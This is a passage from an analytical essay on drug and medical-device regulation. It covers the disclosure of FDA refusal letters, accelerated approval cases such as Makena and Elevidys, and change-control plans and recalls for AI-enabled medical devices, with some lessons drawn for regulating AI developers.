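For most of the FDA's history, a complete response letter was confidential unless the company released it or the FDA later approved the drug. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues used the agency's access to compare 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. They divided the letters into 687 statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%). For statements about safety, the releases matched 22 of 150 (15%). In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched none of the letter's statements.

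The companies were more open about some things than others. The FDA asked for a new trial in 32 of the letters, and 19 press releases mentioned it. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug. That is too important to leave out of even a short press release, but only one mentioned it.

Companies said even less when the FDA refused to begin a review. Chahal and colleagues found public mention of only 16 of the 103 refusal letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Companies with US-traded shares disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Private companies disclosed one of their 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares. This suggests that companies publicly disclose setbacks mainly when investors can demand it.

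In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters. *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that the industry replied that the letters contained confidential commercial information and that releasing them without permission would be illegal. The FDA didn't act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who later headed the agency, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes him explaining that the obstacle was the staff needed to redact the letters, and never the industry's objections.

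The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in July 2025, with more than 200 about drugs it had since approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most of these were already public. The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed drug maker, then resumed in July. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. But *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reported that the agency had posted two refusals from that month, to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics, by 2 December.

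Nobody has repeated Lurie's comparison for the period since the FDA began publishing its refusal letters. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* believe companies now reveal more because the FDA may soon publish a letter that contradicts them. Disc Medicine released its letter when it announced in February 2026 that the FDA had refused its drug. Ascelia Pharma at first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. PharmaVoice reports that the company issued a fuller account days after the letter appeared. The FDA had objected that a second reading of the company's scans, by newly trained readers, might have been biased. Ascelia disputed this.

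Publication could also make companies less candid with the regulator. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules and may hinder its discussions with companies. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies will write their applications differently once they expect the replies to become public, and the FDA will write its letters differently too.

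Publishing the FDA's complete response letters seems unlikely to make drug companies disclose much less, because they must submit their trial results either way. Companies might be less open in informal discussions, but the minutes of their meetings with the FDA remain private. European practice also suggests that drug approval can still work when refusals are made public. The European Medicines Agency usually publishes an account of its refusals and withdrawn applications. Companies there must justify each redaction they request, and the agency has the final say, according to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. Publicity would be riskier for an AI regulator that depends on voluntary cooperation, because developers could respond by sharing less.

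### Vioxx and Zolgensma

These studies suggest that companies tell the FDA much more than they tell the public. The case of Merck's painkiller Vioxx broadly fits that pattern, but it also shows that a regulator can have the evidence and still act slowly. A large trial, which ended after the FDA had approved Vioxx, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to see whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. More patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen. Merck gave the FDA these results and argued that naproxen must protect the heart.

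The journal article about the trial left out some heart attacks that Merck had reported to the FDA. Its authors said these had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis, but the journal's editors later published an expression of concern. Meanwhile, the FDA had to negotiate a new warning with Merck, which was already selling the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx only after another trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo, a difference that naproxen could not explain.

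Researchers who studied internal Merck documents that emerged in lawsuits concluded that the company had also been slow to give the FDA an analysis showing more deaths among Vioxx patients in its Alzheimer's trials. Merck rejected that conclusion. If the researchers were right, Merck became less open with the FDA after Vioxx was approved, which would fit the AI Now Institute's view that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on the market.

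Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, is a clearer case of pre-sale review failing. Its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, included manipulated data from mouse tests in its application. The FDA said that AveXis had known about the manipulation before the approval but reported it only afterwards. Novartis said it had wanted to complete its own investigation first. The agency concluded that the human trials still supported the treatment and left it on the market.

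Reviewers who reanalyse raw data can catch a misleading calculation, but they can't easily tell whether someone altered the data before submitting them. Finding that out takes a laboratory inspection or someone inside the company who speaks up. Lurie's and Turner's comparisons would also have missed the manipulation, because they assume the FDA's file is accurate and show only what the public version leaves out.

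Whatever AveXis's reasons for waiting, the timing of a disclosure also affects how much a company stands to lose. A company that admits to a problem just before the decision may delay all of its sales. If it waits until after approval, it risks only what the regulator is prepared to take back, and few regulators would readily withdraw a working treatment from children with a deadly disease. A single decision therefore gives companies the strongest reason to withhold problems just before approval, when the regulator most needs to know about them.

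## Conditional drug approval with proof due later

The FDA can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients, as long as the company then runs a study to find out. This lets the company admit that its evidence is incomplete, which would get a standard application rejected, but the study's results could end its sales.

### From an early sign to full approval

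The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, when people were dying while new drugs went through long trials. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, if it is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For example, a scan may show that a tumour has shrunk before anyone knows whether the patient will live longer. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that standard approval is stricter, because the FDA accepts a surrogate only if research has already shown that it reliably predicts benefit, as lower LDL cholesterol does for heart disease.

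The company can then sell the drug to any patient its label covers while it runs a confirmatory study. The FDA must set the study's conditions, which may include how many patients to enrol and when to finish, by the day of approval. If the study shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. It may withdraw approval if the study fails, if the company doesn't pursue the study with "due diligence", if other evidence undermines the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. Withdrawal is optional, so the FDA can leave a drug on sale after a failed study.

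Surrogate endpoints predict a drug's benefit but not its harms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that evidence of harm often builds up faster than proof of benefit. Independent boards monitor patients in a study and can recommend stopping it early, but people who take the drug outside the study don't have this protection. Pfizer withdrew its sickle cell drug Oxbryta in 2024, five years after its accelerated approval, because patients who took it had more of the disease's painful crises and a greater risk of death.

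### The case for not waiting

People with a fatal disease may die before a drug is proven to work. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, a breakthrough against one form of leukaemia, and Merck says it made the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Patients, companies and insurers generally accept that some of these drugs will fail. One patient representative told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that patients expect transparency and accountability but not perfection, and a late study can feel to them "like a broken promise".

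Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, gained from early access. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 patients took a cancer drug for one of 90 uses that had accelerated approval. They gained about 76,000 years of life in total, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals produced more than two-thirds of that gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that extends life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. The estimate counts only survival, so it leaves out the benefit of drugs that made patients feel better without extending their lives.

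The case for early access to cancer drugs therefore rests largely on a few very good ones. Regulators may be able to recognise some of them in advance. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign and a small one a bad sign.

### Approvals that expire in Europe and Japan

An accelerated approval in the United States lasts until the FDA withdraws it. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. The authorisation lists "specific obligations", usually studies with deadlines, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) checks progress on them at each renewal. For a drug to qualify, the agency must conclude that the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk of the missing data, and that the company will probably be able to supply those data. The evidence doesn't have to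 come from a surrogate endpoint.

Yearly renewal should help the regulator, because it doesn't have to make a case for withdrawal when a company fails to satisfy it; the permission simply lapses. Yet Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, kept its conditional authorisation for years while its maker, PTC Therapeutics, tried to confirm that the drug worked. The EMA's scientific committee eventually advised against renewal. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, sent that advice back for reconsideration before declining to renew the authorisation.

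Japan can grant fixed-term approval to regenerative medicines, such as cell and gene therapies, if they appear safe and are likely to work. Before the term ends, the company must apply again with better evidence or stop selling. Two of the early products lost their approval. Terumo's HeartSheet used sheets of the patient's own muscle cells to treat severe heart failure, and government advisers concluded that the follow-up data did not show that it worked. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval of Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, after data collected during sales failed to match its earlier results. Both companies had to seek full approval by a deadline, which led to a decision on each product, but patients and insurers had already paid for treatments that nobody had shown to work.

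The EMA also tried something closer to staged approval in a pilot called adaptive pathways. A company would first seek approval for a small group of patients in great need, then for wider groups as evidence came in, partly from records of routine treatment. Companies discussed their plans early with regulators and with the bodies that decide what health services will pay for. The EMA described these informal talks as a "safe harbour", where a company could explore a plan's weaknesses without committing itself.

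Critics, including Germany's institute for assessing medicines, IQWiG, feared that the pilot would make weak early evidence the norm rather than the exception. They doubted that treatment records could replace randomised trials, because doctors choose who gets a drug and the patients they choose may differ from the rest. They also doubted that regulators could limit prescriptions to the small initial group of patients, or withdraw a drug if later results were disappointing. The EMA replied that it was using existing legal routes and had not lowered its standards, but this didn't address the concern about withdrawal.

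### How often the proof arrives

The success rate of conditional approval depends on which drugs one counts and how long one waits. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers drugs for all diseases. A 2024 study by Ian Liu and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), covers cancer drugs. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) reports a more recent count by Friends of Cancer Research.

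| Count | Sample | Date of approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 278 approvals, all diseases | 1992–2021 | 104 with unfinished studies in May 2022, of which 35 had a study past its original deadline |
| Liu's team | 46 uses of cancer drugs, followed for more than five years | 2013–2017 | 29 converted, 10 withdrawn, 7 unresolved |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 approvals, all diseases | 1992–2024 | 189 converted, 45 withdrawn, 110 unresolved |

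Most of the unfinished studies in the inspector general's count were still within their deadlines. But Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs whose studies were late. Four approvals had studies five to almost twelve years late.

A drug use can convert to full approval without proof of clinical benefit. Inside Precision Medicine reports that only 20 of the 29 converted uses in Liu's sample had been shown to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research that helps explain this. For more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory study also relied on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA can have good reasons to accept such a study. For instance, a real survival benefit is hard to detect if patients in the control group switch to the new drug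 when their disease worsens.

Regulators and companies have become quicker to withdraw cancer drugs that fail. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Liu's team found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017, while the time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Another analysis, cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, also found faster withdrawals, but it found that conversion had sped up too, from an average of 4.3 years before 2014 to 2.3 years since. Some of that improvement may not be real, because a drug approved in 2022 could enter the average only if its case had already been decided.

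### Makena

The drug Makena shows how long withdrawal can take when a company resists. In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to this hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, a smaller share of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a larger study to find out.

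*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the results came in 2019, three years late. Among 1,708 women in nine countries, 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Deaths and serious problems among newborns were about as common in both groups (5.4% with Makena and 5.2% with the placebo). Makena did no better than the placebo even at preventing births before 37 weeks, the measure on which the FDA had approved it.

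An advisory committee voted 9–7 in favour of withdrawal that year, but the FDA's drug centre didn't propose it until October 2020. AMAG, which then owned Makena, asked for a hearing nine days later. According to Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the FDA didn't grant the hearing until August 2021. The two sides then spent more than a year on preparations, including disputes over documents, before the hearing took place in October 2022.

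By then Covis had bought AMAG. Covis conceded that the study had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but argued that the women in it had been at lower risk than those in the first trial and that most of them lived outside the United States. It presented an analysis of 87 higher-risk women in which the drug seemed to work according to a new measure. Covis asked to keep selling Makena to women like these while it ran another study.

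The FDA's scientists replied that they had found no effect in any of the subgroups named before the study began. They also doubted that keeping the drug on sale would make another study easier to run. The committee's patient representative also said that if she were offered a place in a trial while the drug was on the market, she would find a way to get the drug. The advisers voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale.

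In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw the drug, but wanted time for patients to finish their courses and for the company to use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April. Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never before forced a drug approved on early data off the market. In 2011 it had revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer against the maker's wishes, but Avastin remained on sale for other cancers.

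The withdrawal came 30 months after the FDA proposed it and about four years after the failed study. BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023) puts the drug's total sales at more than $1.5 billion over 12 years, an average of more than $10 million a month. A company can therefore profit from contesting a withdrawal even if it expects to lose. Covis could contest this one without hiding the failed study, by accepting the numbers in public and disputing what they meant.

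### Starting the study before the sale

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA's advisers had voted against standard approval, but the agency then gave the drug accelerated approval because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned after that decision.

The new law lets the FDA require a confirmatory study to be under way before approving a drug. Companies must report on the study every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also sets out a faster withdrawal procedure, in which the company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA must consult an advisory committee only if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the matter.

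Starting the confirmatory study before approval helps because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. The FDA approved the lymphoma drug Folotyn in 2009 with no confirmatory study running, and the current study should finish in 2030. According to FDA data reported by the Pink Sheet, cancer drugs move from conditional to full approval nearly two years sooner if the study is under way at the time of conditional approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also found that studies finished faster if they began before approval. Some of the difference may arise because companies with more money and more confidence in their drug can start earlier. Richard Pazdur, an FDA cancer official, said at an event covered by the Pink Sheet that trouble comes from underfunded companies that want a foot in the door.

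*Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft FDA guidance, explains when a trial counts as under way. In Kaltenboeck and colleagues' summary, the trial needs a realistic completion date, evidence of progress, and a start to enrolment. The FDA has already been flexible about this. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for its confirmatory study by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it couldn't easily start the study before then. The company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

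Only one company has contested a withdrawal under the new procedure, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Its myeloma drug, Pepaxto, left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawal, compared with 11 months for Avastin's breast cancer use and 30 for Makena. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to act voluntarily. The increase began before the reform, so the new law did not cause all of it. Speed still depends on the agency's willingness to act. A confirmatory study of the liver drug Ocaliva failed in 2024, and the FDA refused the drug full approval, but it stayed on sale until the agency found further safety problems in 2025.

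### What Sarepta disclosed about deaths

Elevidys is a one-off gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that costs $3.2 million. Its first accelerated approval, in 2023, covered only children aged four and five who could still walk, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. The confirmatory study then failed. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and those on a placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

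Parents and patient groups argued that gains on some secondary measures, such as how quickly a child could stand up, mattered in daily life. The study was not designed to settle whether those gains were real. Citeline's *Déjà Vu* recounts that the agency's reviewers were not convinced that Elevidys worked, but Peter Marks, who headed its biologics centre, overruled them in 2024. The agency fully approved the treatment for children who could walk and granted a new accelerated approval for patients who couldn't.

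In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. Their deaths were announced in March and June (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2025). The FDA also knew of the danger from its own reporting system, and its list of possible new risks for January to March included deaths from liver damage in patients who couldn't walk (FDA, 2025). In June the maker, Sarepta, stopped shipping the treatment for such patients.

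A third patient, a 51-year-old man in an early trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, SRP-9004, also died of liver failure. Sarepta (2025) said in an open letter to families that it told the FDA on 20 June that his condition was life-threatening and on 3 July that he had died. It said it had also informed clinicians and leaders of patient groups. The public learned of the death from the media on 17 July, and Sarepta told investors the next day.

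By this account, the regulator knew of the death two weeks before the public did. Sarepta argued that SRP-9004 treats a different disease, at a different dose, and is made by a different process. But both therapies use the same kind of virus to carry genes into the body, and the FDA investigated the three deaths together. A family deciding whether to accept Elevidys that month would probably have wanted to know about the death. Clinical trial rules required Sarepta to report it to the FDA, but didn't give these families a right to be told.

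On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, saying there was no new safety information about patients who could walk, for whom the drug already had full approval. Three days later it agreed to pause shipments from 22 July. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the FDA soon allowed its use again in patients who could walk. In November the FDA added its most prominent safety warning and limited Elevidys to those patients. IntuitionLabs lists the accelerated approval for patients who could not walk as formally withdrawn in January 2026.

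Sarepta stopped supplying the conditionally approved group without a public stand-off, but one followed over the fully approved group. This may be because a company is more cooperative while it still needs the regulator's final approval, but both of the boys who died had belonged to the conditionally approved group, which gave Sarepta a strong reason to stop supplying it anyway.

### Why slow answers pay

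Under accelerated approval, a company can admit at market entry that nobody knows whether its drug extends life and still sell it to every eligible patient. The FDA even requires the label to describe the uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, a limited release gave a developer a reason to reveal a risk. Accelerated approval offers a much larger reward for being open about uncertainty.

Companies whose evidence is merely weak can also get that reward. The FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval after the evidence did not persuade the agency's advisers. In a 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG had concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it reviewed. For two, the FDA had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. For one, records of some meetings with the company appeared to be missing, which makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct what the company told the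 agency.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has a reason to delay the study that would show whether it works. Suppose that sales bring in 100 a year, that a failed study would end them, and that a successful one would add 20 a year because more insurers would cover the drug. If the company puts the chance of failure at *p*, delaying the result by a year gains it 100*p* on average and costs it 20(1 − *p*). Delay is profitable on average whenever *p* is above one in six, and the gain grows as *p* rises.

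The evidence fits this pattern. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite research that links late studies to drugs that showed little benefit and raised safety concerns when they were approved, and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that studies of more beneficial drugs finished sooner. These differences could also arise without deliberate delay, because a large benefit takes less time to detect and some diseases are hard to study.

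An unclear result can be almost as useful to a company as a late one. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, an earlier Sarepta drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that raises levels of a missing muscle protein. Key FDA staff had thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit, and the trials showed less than 1%. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published studies in which two similar drugs did not significantly improve patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. It still plans to seek full approval for them.

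An AI developer with conditional permission would have the same reasons to stall if it ran its own follow-up study. A regulator can make stalling less attractive by treating a late study as a sign of bad results. Reports every 180 days help the FDA notice delays early, and the law lets it withdraw a drug for lack of due diligence alone. An expiry date is a stronger deterrent, because the company loses its sales if it waits. But patients who depend on the drug would lose it too, and a regulator that has extended one deadline for their sake will struggle to convince the next company that its deadline is firm.

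## Medical device software and changes approved in advance

A company can retrain medical software on new data months after the FDA has reviewed it, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A company that changes its device significantly must generally submit it for review again, so it may have to keep selling a version it knows how to improve while it waits. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve some future changes along with the device.

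### Three routes to market

Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, in which the company argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the FDA then writes rules for that type. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and is the route most like standard drug approval. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mainly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

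Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the 510(k) route doesn't require a company to test its device prospectively on people. The route also gives a company a reason to make its product look familiar. A developer that looked for new ways its model could fail might find reasons the product doesn't belong on this route. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), a law review article, questions why the FDA treats AI devices as substantially equivalent to earlier ones.

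### What a change plan contains

Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, in the same law that tightened accelerated drug approval. The company submits its plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three-part structure of FDA's December 2024 edition, which gives these details:

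- The description of modifications lists each change the company intends to make and how well the changed device should perform. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the effect of making all the changes together.

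A company that follows its plan can release the listed changes without asking the FDA again. If it departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order against its sale. Changing the plan usually requires a new filing.

The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new filing |
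|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, checked against a different standard of truth |
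| Feeding tube X-ray reader | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

The last row shows how strict the limits are. In the FDA's example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced feeding tubes, but the company still has to file because its plan didn't mention collapsed lungs.

### Adding a new X-ray machine

The feeding tube software flags chest X-rays that probably show a misplaced tube, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The company has tested it only with certain X-ray machines and wants to add another. The company collects images from the new machine, sets some aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest. It then compares the new version with both the original and the most recent previous version.

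Suppose the original software finds 90% of misplaced tubes and the plan allows the new version to do at most 3 percentage points worse, which sets the limit at 87%. (These numbers are invented.) The company tests the new version on 400 images of misplaced tubes, and it finds 356 of them, or 89%. The update still fails because the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 85.9%, so the company can't rule out an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If the new version had found 89% of 1,600 misplaced tubes, the lower end of the interval would have been 87.5% and the update would have passed.

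If the new version passes, the company updates the label, tells users and releases it. If it fails, the company must record the result and hold the change back, though it may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A version that really finds exactly 87% of misplaced tubes would pass about one test in 40, but would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten tests on fresh images. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it.

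Companies have begun to use such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

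### Whether a plan reveals risks

A change plan can reveal weaknesses in the product the company is about to sell. A company that plans to retrain its monitor to reduce false alarms is telling the FDA that the monitor gives too many. In the ventilator example, the company plans to retrain its software for one group of patients because it didn't have enough data on them before.

The company also has fairly little to lose by being candid. If it and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. The company may then lose advance approval for a risky change it described frankly, but it can still sell the current version as a fallback, much like the limited release in the earlier invented example.

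The company chooses which changes to list in its plan, and the FDA wants changes that maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so the plan mostly describes improvements the company expects to work. The impact assessment covers the risks the company can foresee, but many failures of medical AI are hard to foresee. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review finding that even programs with strong clinical data before release often do worse in varied real-world settings.

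The FDA also doesn't routinely see the test results. The company keeps them in its own files, and an inspector can ask for them. If the company later files for some other change, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes already made under the plan, but not of those that failed. Drug companies, by contrast, must tell the agency about a trial in advance and then submit the result. A change plan sets the test and the pass mark in advance, which makes it harder for the company to change the standard later, but the FDA still has to trust the company's judgment of whether an update passed. Requiring companies to report every failed update would give the FDA much of the missing information with little extra work, since companies must record the failures anyway.

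### Few plans, and thin public summaries

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a change plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers thought companies were missing an opportunity to improve their devices, but couldn't identify what was stopping them. One likely reason is the work involved in writing a plan. Lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate how long it takes. A company may also not know yet which changes it will want.

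The FDA recommends that companies describe their plans in each device's public summary, leaving out trade secrets. In Dabek's study, 90% of the plans had a public list of changes and 83% had a public protocol, but only 72% had a public impact assessment, which covers what might go wrong.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It scored their public documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or specified how far performance would have to fall before the company retrained the model. The companies may have given the FDA these details in private, but a hospital that relies on the public summary can't tell when the company would act on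 a decline.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. A provider of a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless it defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. A vague definition would let the provider make more changes without a new assessment, and the regulator would know less about them in advance.

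### Pre-Cert: approving the company

The FDA has also tried judging the company rather than each product. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot with nine companies. A company that showed "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a faster review of its software, or perhaps no review for low-risk products. It would also monitor how the software performed after release.

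FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how agency staff visited companies, interviewed engineers and security specialists, and collected 250 measures of performance in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). The staff also tested whether appraising a company could replace some of the paperwork in past applications. Brief summaries of an appraisal raised more questions than they answered. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

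The FDA concluded that it couldn't run the programme under existing law, for several reasons:

- It could not require the companies to provide any information beyond what the law already demanded. They volunteered more, but in forms that were hard to compare.
- A federal law on paperwork makes an agency get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more parties. The FDA therefore stopped at nine companies.
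- It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo applications, and few of the nine companies' products qualified.
- Any special rules it wrote for a pilot product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot.

At least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. But new powers would not have solved everything, because a careful company can still build a model that misreads X-rays. The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

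Pre-Cert might have given the FDA a regular view of complaints, defects and withdrawn updates across a company's products, which change plans don't provide. Its effect on honesty is harder to predict. A certified company caught hiding a defect could lose its fast route for every product, which would make concealment riskier. But reporting a serious defect could also threaten the company's certification, which would give it more reason to hide the defect. The result would depend on whether the FDA treated a reported defect as a sign of poor quality or of good monitoring.

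### Missing test reports and recalls

Lee and colleagues examined whether AI devices with no reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial.

Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, with a recall counted once for each device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices.

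Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

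The study measured what companies had reported, so a device in the "no validation" group may have been tested even though its public summary doesn't mention it. Whether or not the device was tested, a missing test report is a warning sign for a hospital choosing software, like the unlabelled box of apples in Grossman's argument. The study can't show that missing tests caused the recalls, because users also have more chances to find faults in widely used products.

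Whether a fault leads to a recall also depends partly on the company's honesty. One company may announce a fault and recall the product, while another fixes the same fault in a routine update. Lee and colleagues left out updates that weren't labelled as recalls, so the second company would look safer in their data. Databases of device incidents have similar problems.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The second option would be conditional approval, much like Japan's fixed-term approval of cell and gene therapies.

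### Britain's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock lets companies work on difficult regulatory questions with Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, before they seek permission to sell. The regulator selects a few products and brings in specialists from the health service and from the private bodies that certify devices. They discuss how each product might fail and what evidence would show that it is safe, and some companies test their product on simulated or real hospital data. Philips, an early participant, brought software that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, where an invented finding could mislead a doctor. Another, Newton's Tree, worked on ways to detect when a hospital's AI tool starts to perform worse.

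Taking part doesn't amount to approval, so a company doesn't lose a permit over a bad result in the Airlock. That should make it easier to discuss a weakness openly, which is what the European Medicines Agency hoped its "safe harbour" talks on drugs would do. But the company still knows that the same regulator will oversee its product later. Participation is also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can stay away.

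### Generative and self-updating devices

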